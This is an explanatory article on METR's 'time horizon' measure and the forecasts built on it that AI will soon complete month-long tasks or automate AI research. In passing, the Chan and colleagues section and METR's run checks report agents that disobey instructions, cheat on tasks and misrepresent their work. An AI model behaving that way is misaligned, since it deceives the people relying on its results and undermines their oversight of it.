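# Claims that AI will soon complete months of human work: how the estimates are made and how far to trust them

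## What is claimed, and what a month of human work means

Since early 2025, AI researchers and several AI companies have predicted that AI systems will soon complete work that takes a person weeks or months, mostly in software engineering and AI research. Most of these predictions rest on one measure, the time horizon, which was introduced in March 2025 by METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It rates a system by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks the system can complete. By that measure, the best systems went from about two seconds in 2019 to at least 16 hours in 2026. The predictions assume that this growth will continue.

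### Agents, tasks and time horizons

METR tests AI agents. An agent is an AI model set up to work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. For example, it might write some code, run it, read the error message and try again. METR gives every agent the same fixed set of tasks, called the task suite. The suite has 228 tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. A much longer one is to make a program that simulates trades run thirty times faster, which takes a person about eight hours.

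Those three seconds and eight hours are human time, meaning how long a skilled person takes to do the task, or would take by METR's estimate. A task's human time is the same whichever agent attempts it.

Agents succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long humans take on tasks that METR estimates the agent would complete half the time. For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, that was about four minutes. An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt on about a third of the tasks, failed in every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

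METR also reports time horizons at an 80% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon measure, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If that ratio held, a system with a one-month 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of only 28 to 42 hours, or about a working week at most.

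A month in these estimates means 167 working hours, not the 730 or so hours in a calendar month. Kwa and colleagues chose a month as their marker for two reasons. The first is an argument by the researcher Richard Ngo that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for a task would exceed human performance at founding startups, writing large applications and making scientific discoveries. The second is that new employees begin to be useful after roughly a month. From this they conjectured that a system with a one-month horizon, which did not exist when they wrote, might be able to pick up the background knowledge of a workplace as an employee does.

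### The claims

Kwa and colleagues predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to automate "many software tasks that currently take humans a month", with a 50% success rate. The prediction depends on the trend continuing and on results from the test tasks generalising to real software work. Their central date for a one-month horizon is mid-2029. The paper gives the range around it inconsistently, as mid-2028 to mid-2031 in the introduction and as an 80% confidence interval of mid-2028 to mid-2030 in the discussion. They restrict the forecast to software tasks, but they suspect that a system this capable at software would also be capable at much else, and they do not rule out that it could transform society even at 50% reliability.

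Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a shorter-range version in June 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, contains the forecast that in 2027 AI systems "could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks", if the trend holds. It attaches no probability. The main text describes the trend as one in tasks that models can "reliably" complete, and a reader has to go to the first footnote to learn that the reliability in question is 50%. (The footnote adds that the trend looks the same at 80%. That is a statement about the rate of growth. The tasks themselves are much shorter at 80%.)

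Probably the most influential claim in public debate comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, along with Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They examine whether AI systems that do AI research and development (R&D) could compress years of progress into months. From what they call "tentative extrapolations", they forecast that by mid-2028 AI systems will carry out AI R&D projects that last months. They give no success rate and no probability. Alongside the forecast, they list weaknesses of current systems: agents sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, and good test scores may not lead to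 real productivity. In the abstract, they write more firmly that AI is "on track" to take over most of this work in the next few years.

Chan and colleagues explain in an endnote that these extrapolations extend METR's time horizon at the faster pace it has kept since 2024. Anthropic's forecast also extends METR's trend. The three forecasts therefore come from one series of measurements, and their agreement adds little to the evidence. They differ mainly in the doubling time used for the horizon.

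OpenAI's claim, by contrast, is a target, stated without a success rate, probability or task length. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), a company post of 6 September, reports "strong progress toward creating an automated AI researcher by March of 2028". According to The Information, Pachocki had already predicted in 2025 that systems would be able to do "more advanced" AI research by then. Accounts of what the system would do vary. OpenAI describes a researcher working under human supervision. Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions, and Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took the announcement to mean that the system would carry out entire research projects. OpenAI is more specific about the stage it says it has already reached, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined research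 tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Only Clark, writing for himself, gives a probability for his forecast. In *Automating AI Research*, a May issue of his newsletter, Clark (2026) puts the chance of AI R&D with no human involved by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He means a system that could plausibly build its own successor, which is far more demanding than a month-long software task. He says he came to this view reluctantly, from public information.

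The people behind these claims overlap, as do the data. Clark co-wrote Anthropic's piece and the September paper, and Pachocki co-wrote that paper and is the public spokesman for OpenAI's target. The list above therefore contains fewer independent judgments than entries. Clark and Pachocki could still be right, and they see internal evidence that outsiders do not.

### Three things "months of work" can mean

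"A month of human work" can mean a single task that would take one person a month, in which the later hours depend on the earlier ones. METR's example is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The time horizon is about tasks like this, and METR wants every task in its suite to be a coherent unit that nobody could easily split up.

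"Months of human work" can also mean the total time people would need for many small tasks. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems add up to a thousand hours of work, but METR counts them as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each solve one.

"Months of human work" can also refer to a finished project that a team would have needed months to build. Such projects include deciding what to build, waiting for colleagues and changing plans halfway. The total labour also differs from the time elapsed. Six people working for two months put in twelve months of work, but perhaps none of them had a single task longer than a week.

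An event at Anthropic shows how much these can differ. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. That is 48 work months, or about 8,000 hours, which averages to about ten hours per fix. Anthropic puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, a model it released that February, at 12 hours. So the event does not require any AI to be capable of a month-long task, although a few fixes could have been much longer than the average, and Anthropic gives no breakdown. Nor did the fixes amount to a finished project that a team had set out to build, since they repaired existing software. "AI does four years of work" would be a fair headline only for the total. The four years are also one engineer's guess, since nobody timed a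 person doing the same work.

A month-long task can also produce very little output. If an agent takes an afternoon to trace a single fault that would have taken an engineer a month to find, it has completed a month-long task, even though the only output is one changed line of code.

Kwa and colleagues, like Anthropic, make predictions about single tasks. Chan and colleagues make a claim about projects, but the endnote supporting it is about tasks that require several months of expert time. They connect the two by noting that several months is "well within the range of many AI R&D projects". The durations match, but a research project may not behave like one very long test task. OpenAI describes its target as a job, which fits none of the three meanings well.

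### What a 40-hour horizon would not mean

If METR reported a 50% horizon of 40 hours for a new agent, the 40 hours would be the time a person would need for the tasks, rather than the agent's running time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude took about two hours to find the setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

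Running time can also be longer than the time people spend on a problem. In another case from the same piece, a group of Claude agents spent 800 cumulative hours on an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it, with a much weaker result. The 800 hours don't show that the problem would take a person five months. A figure in OpenAI's September post could be misread in the same way. The post says that OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. OpenAI calculated this by dividing the hours that agents ran by eight, so it doesn't measure how long people would have needed to do the same work.

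A 40-hour horizon would not mean that the agent can do whatever a person does in a week, either. METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can check the result. A typical working week contains meetings, half-stated requests and work that relies on knowledge built up over years in the job. METR advises readers to think of a new hire or outside contractor with little or no prior knowledge of the project. The kind of work matters at least as much. Writing for METR (2026) about common misreadings of the measure, one of the original paper's main authors reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. He also warns that people cannot necessarily hand over every task shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth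 automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

### From a stopwatch to a forecast

Any claim built on the time horizon passes through five steps.

1. Timing people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. Where it has no reliable time, it uses an estimate.
2. Testing the AI. Each agent attempts the same tasks several times, and a program scores the results.
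3. Fitting a curve. METR fits a curve of the chance of success against human time and reads off the point where it crosses 50%.
4. Extending the trend. Forecasters plot the horizons of successive models against their release dates and continue the line beyond the last measurement, for instance until it reaches 167 hours.
5. Carrying the result over to real work. Here the forecaster assumes that what held for the test tasks will also hold for the work people are paid to do.

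An error at any step carries into later steps, but some steps are less certain than others. Kwa and colleagues attribute most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to the difference between test tasks and real ones, but their published range of dates leaves both out. Measuring capabilities is also becoming harder as agents pass the hardest tasks. The full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

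The fifth step has drawn the sharpest criticism. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the horizon measures performance on benchmarks (standardised tests) and greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He cites what OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their own companies. METR's staff accept part of this. The staff member who listed the misreadings calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because most month-long human work involves other people, while METR had no tasks in which an agent goes back and forth with a person. Without such tasks, he thinks there is no right answer to whether a system with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone or only with a manager's regular feedback.

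## Choosing the tasks and timing the people who do them

METR built its suite from three collections of tasks, which take people from about a second to 30 hours. The largest is HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), METR's own set of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of its tasks, the shortest of which take a person about a minute. RE-Bench supplies seven research engineering problems in machine learning, each with a human time of eight hours. The other 66 tasks are "software atomic actions" (SWAA), single steps that take between one and 30 seconds. METR wrote these for the time horizon paper because GPT-3 had failed every longer task, and METR needed tasks that old models could sometimes do to measure the early part of the trend.

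| Human time | Collection | Sample task |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | SWAA | Say which of four files most likely contains a password |
| 1 minute | HCAST | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | HCAST | Find and fix an error in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | HCAST | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | RE-Bench | Restore a language model after someone has scrambled the numbers that represent its vocabulary |

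Every HCAST task consists of written instructions, starting materials such as code or data, and a program that scores the result. METR looked for tasks that use economically valuable skills and that someone with a few years' experience could solve, whereas the designers of many benchmarks look for the tasks that are hardest for current AI. An agent must be able to do the whole task by typing commands, and the instructions should contain nearly everything it needs to know. METR had a person complete each task at least once to confirm that it was possible. For the SWAA tasks, METR wrote all 71 drafts before any AI had attempted them, then dropped five that more than one person had failed. METR keeps most HCAST tasks private so that AI models are not trained on them.

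Some tasks are nearly identical, such as building a small crossword and a slightly larger one. METR groups these into families and gives each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1/√*n*, so nine crosswords count as much as three unrelated tasks.

These principles for judging candidate tasks leave a lot of room for choice. METR did not draw its tasks at random from all software work, so a different team following the same principles could have built a noticeably easier or harder suite.

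### How the suite changed in 2026

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 HCAST tasks that had since passed its quality checks, removed 15 existing tasks and revised 53. The removals and revisions mostly dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring and tasks that an agent could easily pass by cheating. METR changed the human time for 26 of the revised tasks.

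The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on six of the original 14 but only five of the 31, and used estimates for the rest.

The new suite also changed the estimated doubling time for models released since 2023, from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which makes the trend between them steeper. The two calculations cover mostly the same models, and METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs. It thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, as one would expect without rigid selection criteria. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but that calculation reuses the old measurements of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

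Even the larger suite was soon "nearly saturated", according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026): the best systems could pass almost all of it. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues therefore added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that test judgment. In one, a model designs a new test for AI systems and METR's researchers score the design. In the other, a model scores philosophical arguments. The January figure of five timed tasks in 31 predates these additions.

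### How METR gets its human times

For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hires outside contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Kwa and colleagues report that the contractors average about five years of relevant experience and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They have not seen the task before. They work in the same computer environment as the agents, and METR records their screens and audio to catch cheating. METR pays them for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other contractors.

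METR's own employees did the SWAA tasks because the contractors' set-up adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds to each attempt, which is too much when a task takes only two seconds. The employees used a web page that started the clock once they had read the general instructions and stopped it when they chose an answer.

In total, the 2025 paper draws on more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. (An appendix gives the same number of successes but about 460 attempts, for HCAST alone.) METR combines the times of the successful attempts by taking their geometric mean:

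*T* = (*t*₁ × *t*₂ × … × *t*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the contractors' times, which gives less weight to the occasional very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one contractor takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts AI success better than the ordinary average.

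For the RE-Bench tasks, METR instead gave each contractor eight hours to get the best result they could. It set the human time at eight hours and the pass mark at the average score of people who had spent between seven and nine hours. The contractors could use AI tools on these tasks, so the pass mark may be higher than it would have been without them, which would make agents look slightly weaker than they are.

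The 2025 suite includes 21 tasks, all from HCAST, that nobody had succeeded at under the proper conditions. METR estimated the human time for these from the length of informal trial runs and the times for similar tasks. *Think Fast* (2026), which reuses the public part of HCAST, describes these estimates as forecasts by each task's creator.

METR will find it hard to replace estimated task times with measured ones as tasks get longer. Three attempts at one month-long task would take about 500 hours, a fifth of all the human work behind the 2025 paper, and some of those attempts would probably fail. Kwa and colleagues warned that collecting human attempts at long tasks could become impractical. A claim that an AI has reached a month-long horizon may therefore rest largely on estimates of how long the tasks would take people.

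### Which way the errors point

Errors in the human times carry over directly into the horizons. If METR rates a ten-hour task at five hours, an agent that completes it gets credit for only half the work, which makes AI look less capable. Overestimating the human times makes AI look more capable than it is.

Leaving out failed attempts makes the time estimates too short. Suppose four people try a task. One finishes in five hours, another in six, and two give up after eight. METR would rate the task at about five and a half hours, although the two who gave up had already worked longer than that and might have needed much more time to finish. The problem is worst on long tasks, where contractors often succeeded less than half the time.

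METR left the failures out because many people seemed to fail for reasons that do not apply to an AI, such as boredom, interruption or a lack of the right expertise. The payment scheme also encouraged failure, because a contractor who was stuck could earn more by making a quick guess or giving up and moving to another task. Kwa and colleagues calculated a 50% time horizon of about 1.5 hours for the contractors themselves, which they consider artificially low. METR was willing to pay them for eight hours. Still, some of the failures must reflect real difficulty, and leaving those out understates what the AI systems can do.

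*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) recalculated the horizons without treating each human time as exactly known. Taking failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, so a reported horizon of 40 hours would become 51 to 59 hours. The reanalysis is a blog post, and AI wrote practically all of its code, but the author has published the code so that others can check it.

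Having few attempts per task makes the human times less precise but doesn't bias them in a consistent direction. The 2025 data contain between three and four successful attempts for each HCAST or RE-Bench task that METR timed, so one unusually quick or slow person can change a task's human time a lot. These errors partly cancel out across many tasks. ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%, a modest increase because the intervals were already wide.

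Witkin is harsher about the sample in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that METR based its results on an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of its authors' peers and was less open about this than about its unrealistic tasks. He is right that the sample is small for individual tasks, but less right about the whole pool, since *Think Fast* puts the number of people behind HCAST at 140. His charge of bias is stronger, because averaging over more tasks doesn't correct for people who are all unusual in the same way. But Kwa and colleagues think their contractors are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. If so, the human times, and therefore the horizons, are too short, and the bias understates AI's abilities.

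Nobody knows whether METR's guessed times tend to be too long or too short. The nearest thing to a test comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real fixes to open-source software, whose makers had asked people to estimate how long each fix would take. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors four fixes estimated at under 15 minutes, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two fixes estimated at one to four hours took between two and three hours each. Some of the overrun on the short fixes is probably because the estimates assumed an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. The comparison suggests that people can badly underestimate short jobs, but METR's guesses matter mostly for long ones, and the two longer fixes are very little evidence.

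### Contractors and maintainers

The largest discrepancy comes from what people know before they start. Kwa and colleagues took five issues (reported faults or requested changes) from one of METR's own code repositories and timed both contractors and maintainers, the staff who look after that code, on them. The maintainers were five to 18 times faster.

One issue concerned a program that crashed because it could not find a file. A maintainer fixed it in five minutes and a contractor in 81, and both fixes were good enough to use unchanged. Another required adding simple comments to ten files, which took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. Contractors lost time on things that every maintainer knew, such as what a particular tool in the code base was for.

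Kwa and colleagues also ran three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, on these issues. The models did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, and much worse than expected from the maintainers'. In about 30 attempts, they never fully completed the task of adding comments, which a maintainer would call a five-minute job. The models had a different weakness from the contractors. They knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of a working code base.

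The horizon is therefore too high an estimate of how much of a regular employee's work an AI could do. If the ratios held everywhere, a 40-hour horizon would correspond to jobs that take an experienced maintainer about two to eight hours.

These ratios probably don't hold everywhere. Kwa and colleagues have only four pairs of times, and three are for jobs that took the maintainer five minutes. A newcomer has to learn the code even to make a small change, so the ratio should shrink as jobs get longer. The longest issue took a maintainer almost four hours, but Kwa and colleagues have no contractor's time to compare with it. (The lowest ratio may be too low, because the contractor submitted a fix that still needed changes.) METR also designs the tasks in its suite to require little background knowledge, so an employee would have less of an advantage on them than on these issues. The comparison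 is strong evidence that context matters on small changes to real code, but it doesn't show much about how large the correction should be for a week's work.

### Why the trend survives when the horizons don't

In the reanalysis, ErnestScribbler also tested what would happen if all the human times were wrong in the same direction. An error as large as the typical spread between people doing the same task would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3, up or down. A reported horizon of 40 hours could then be 17 hours, about two days' work, or 92 hours, more than two weeks' work. The error is hypothetical, so the test does not show that METR's figures are off by that much, but it does show that the human times leave the length of the horizons quite uncertain.

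The doubling time, by contrast, moved by less than 10% in every variation that ErnestScribbler tried.

The reason is that a doubling time depends only on the ratios between horizons. If *h* is the horizon and *t* is the release date, the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log *h* = *a* + *bt*

If every human time is too long by a factor *k*, every horizon is also too long by *k*, and the line becomes log *h* = (*a* + log *k*) + *bt*. The slope *b* stays the same, and so does the doubling time, log 2 / *b*. For example, if an AI system's measured horizon goes from one hour to two, but the true figures are 30 minutes and one hour, its horizon has still doubled.

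An error in the measured horizon therefore changes a forecast much less than an error in the doubling time does. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching 167 hours would take about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at the 218-day doubling time they use. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the forecast would need one more doubling and slip by 0.6 years, whereas it would slip by 4.8 years if the true doubling time were twice as long. Even ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 amounts to only about 1.2 doublings, or five months at the 131-day pace.

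All this assumes that the error is the same at every task length. An error that differs between short and long tasks changes the slope of the trend line, because older, weaker models' horizons depend mainly on short tasks and newer models' horizons on long ones. On SWE-bench Verified, where the time estimates were far too low for the easiest fixes, Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of about 70 days. On their own tasks, the doubling time was 143 days for models released in 2024. They think the low estimates made the older models' horizons too short, so growth looked too fast.

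METR's own suite also shows signs of unevenness. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* compares how long tasks take people with how hard they were for 26 AI systems. Between about two and 30 minutes, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may be partly because the human times included more than work on the task itself. When METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts, they found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, contractors often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

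People also fail more often on long tasks, so a larger share of those attempts is discarded. Kwa and colleagues say they may be underestimating the pace of improvement as a result. ErnestScribbler's recalculation suggests that the effect on the doubling time is small. The January change of tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, more than any of the adjustments to human times in the reanalysis. The choice of tasks may therefore affect the trend more than the accuracy of the human times does.

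METR tries to match contractors to suitable tasks, and it may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, though this remains untested. If it did, the human times for hard tasks would be too short compared with those for easy tasks, because stronger people work faster. The newest systems would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true doubling time would be shorter.

The size of the effect depends on how much stronger those people were. The rise from GPT-4's four minutes to 16 hours is about eight doublings. If the people who did the longest tasks were twice as fast as those who did the short ones, the true rise would be about nine doublings over the same period, and the doubling time would be about 11% shorter. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

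## Running the AI and calculating its time horizon

Once METR has a human completion time for every task, it runs the AI agent on the same tasks. To do this, it connects the model to a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns the result of each action. Scaffolds can affect scores, so METR chooses and adjusts one on a small set of practice tasks before running the agent on the larger set used for scoring.

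The agent then attempts each task six times, starting afresh each time. A run ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the chunks of text a model reads and writes. A program marks each run as a pass or a fail. METR then checks whether the token limit was too tight and whether the agent cheated. In theory this takes about a day, but in practice it takes at least one to two weeks because software breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to read the suspicious runs.

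Running an agent six times on each of 228 tasks gives 1,368 results, but they contain much less information than 1,368 independent results would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reports that in 83% of cases an agent either passed every run of a task or failed every run. If the runs were independent, METR's curve would predict about 60%. An agent that fails a task once will therefore usually fail it again, so METR learns more from a new task than from a seventh run of an old one. Users also can't count on overcoming a 50% failure rate just by asking the agent to try again.

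The 228 tasks also belong to only 79 families of similar tasks. METR weights each family by the square root of the number of tasks in it. This is a compromise between counting every task equally, which would let the large families dominate the result, and counting every family equally, which would give a family with one task as much weight as a family with nine. METR then divides each task's weight equally among its runs.

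### The curve

METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve often used for chances that go from near 100% to near zero:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task, *t* is the task's human time and *h* is the agent's 50% horizon, in the same units as *t*. Base-2 logarithms count doublings, so log₂ *h* − log₂ *t* is the number of times the task's length must double to reach the horizon. The slope, *β*, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*, where *e* is about 2.718.

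When a task is as long as the horizon, the difference between the logarithms is zero. exp(0) is 1, so *p* is 1/2, which is why *h* is the 50% horizon. For shorter tasks, the difference is positive and *p* is above 1/2.

METR fits *h* and *β* separately for each agent, using the pair of values that makes the recorded passes and failures most likely, with the weights taken into account. The fit doesn't use the agent's release date, so the exponential growth in METR's chart is a pattern in the results that the formula doesn't force.

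Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, makes a good example. On the original suite, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives it a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two figures are enough to recover the slope. Setting *p* to 0.8 and rearranging the formula gives:

*β* = ln(0.8/0.2) / log₂(289/27) = 1.386 / 3.42 ≈ 0.41

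where ln is the logarithm to base *e*. With this slope, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of success (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) by exp(−0.41), or about two thirds. At 289 minutes the odds are 1 to 1. At twice that length they are 2 to 3, which is a 40% chance.

| Human time | Chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
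| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 9 hours 38 minutes | 40% |
| 167 hours (one work month) | 11% |

The last row is a calculation from the logistic curve, not a finding. The curve never reaches zero, so it gives some chance of success for a task of any length. The longest tasks in the suite take about 30 hours, so METR has no evidence that Opus 4.5 could complete one in nine month-long tasks.

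### Reading the curve at higher success rates

The same curve gives Opus 4.5 a 95% horizon of just under two minutes. This figure would matter a lot to anyone who wanted to use the model's work unchecked, but it is much less reliable than the 50% horizon.

One problem is that the 95% horizon depends heavily on the slope. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 50% horizon was four to six times as long as the 80% horizon, but for Opus 4.5 it was almost 11 times as long. If Opus 4.5 had the same 50% horizon but a ratio of four to six, its 95% horizon would be between 6 and 15 minutes, three to eight times as long as the one calculated from its actual slope.

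Faulty tasks are another problem, because if one task in twenty had a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent could not succeed more than 95% of the time. METR gives this sensitivity to faulty tasks as one reason for not publishing a 99% horizon. Measuring a 99% horizon would also require many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time people on. METR expects horizons at high success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%, but it has not measured them.

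Even the 80% horizon is less reliable than it looks. Opus 4.5's is 27 minutes, and between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI systems. If an agent succeeds about equally often across that range, a small change in its success rate can move its 80% horizon from one end of the range to the other.

The Decoder notes that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes is about the same as for older models and concludes that Opus 4.5 improved mainly on longer tasks. That may be right, but some of the difference could be noise in the slope. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* fits the curve to some task families and uses it to predict results on the rest. Giving all agents the same slope produced better predictions than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is the same for every agent.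 If that ratio were between four and six, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would have been between 48 and 72 minutes.

### What the confidence intervals cover

METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes, or from under two hours to about 21 hours. It calculates such intervals by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the horizon many times from random redraws of its own data. For each redraw, a program picks task families at random, allowing repeats, then picks tasks within each family and runs of each task in the same way. It fits a new curve to each redraw, and the interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons.

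A typical redraw leaves out more than a third of the families. The original suite had few long tasks, so a strong agent's result could change a lot depending on which of them were drawn. If the redraw left out most of the long tasks that Opus 4.5 had failed, the curve crossed 50% at a much longer task length. The Decoder reports that METR considered the upper limit of over 20 hours likely to be noise from limited data.

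The interval shows how much the horizon might change if METR replaced all its tasks with new ones of the same kind. An interval for repeated tests on the same tasks would be narrower. The interval is too wide for comparing two agents, because both have attempted the same tasks and an unusually hard set would lower both their horizons. Two agents' intervals can therefore overlap even when one agent is clearly better.

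In other respects the intervals are too narrow. They are calculated as if the human times were exact, which has little effect on their width but ignores the chance that all the times are off in the same direction. The calculation also assumes that the logistic shape is right and that METR correctly decided which runs count as cheating. Redrawing can't show whether a better scaffold would improve the same model's performance, or how the agent would do on a different kind of work.

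### The revisions of January and March 2026

METR's changes to its method show roughly how much these decisions matter. In January 2026 it switched to the enlarged suite and different software for running the tests. The table shows the 50% horizons in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets, for seven of the 14 models METR re-estimated.

| Model | Original suite | January 2026 suite | Change |
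|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

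Most of the new horizons fall within the old intervals. The exception in the table is the later version of GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes is just below the old lower limit of 4.0. The additional long tasks narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, reducing its upper limit from 4.4 times the horizon to 2.3 times.

Changing the software had a smaller effect. METR had been using Vivaria, its own system, and moved to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran five models on the original tasks in both systems. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold and prompts suited them better. The other three models' scores did not differ between the systems by a statistically significant amount, yet the horizon of one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rose by a third, from 122 minutes to 164. On the new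 tasks, METR tried three models in both systems and found very little difference.

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, which is a penalty on extreme values when fitting the curve. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A penalty on the slope makes the curve flatter, and this matters most for agents that pass the majority of the tasks, because their 50% point lies beyond most of the data. For example, if an agent passes three quarters of four-hour tasks, its 50% horizon would be about 14 hours with a slope of 0.6 but about 18 hours with a slope of 0.5. This sensitivity to the slope is probably why the correction affected the newest models most.

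Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's data file gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4.9 hours (294 minutes) in October 2026, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The estimate had earlier risen from 289 to 320 minutes.

These corrections are small compared with the pace of the trend. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the 131-day doubling time. GPT-5's 55% increase equals less than three months of progress. The corrections matter more when comparing two models whose time horizons differ by a few tens of percent, especially if only one of the figures predates a revision.

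### When agents pass almost everything

METR can estimate an agent's 50% horizon accurately only if the agent fails a fair number of tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used in the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less. By the time of the report, the best agents had horizons longer than eight hours.

Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a horizon of about 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the interval for this estimate as five to 66 hours and quotes METR's David Rein calling such measurements "extremely noisy". The upper limit is more than twice the length of the longest tasks in the suite, so METR could not have observed an agent's success rate on tasks that long.

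The result still impressed forecasters. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits a forecast, made only a month earlier, that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be below about 15. A 12-hour horizon in February made that forecast look too cautious, although the writer did not take the exact number literally.

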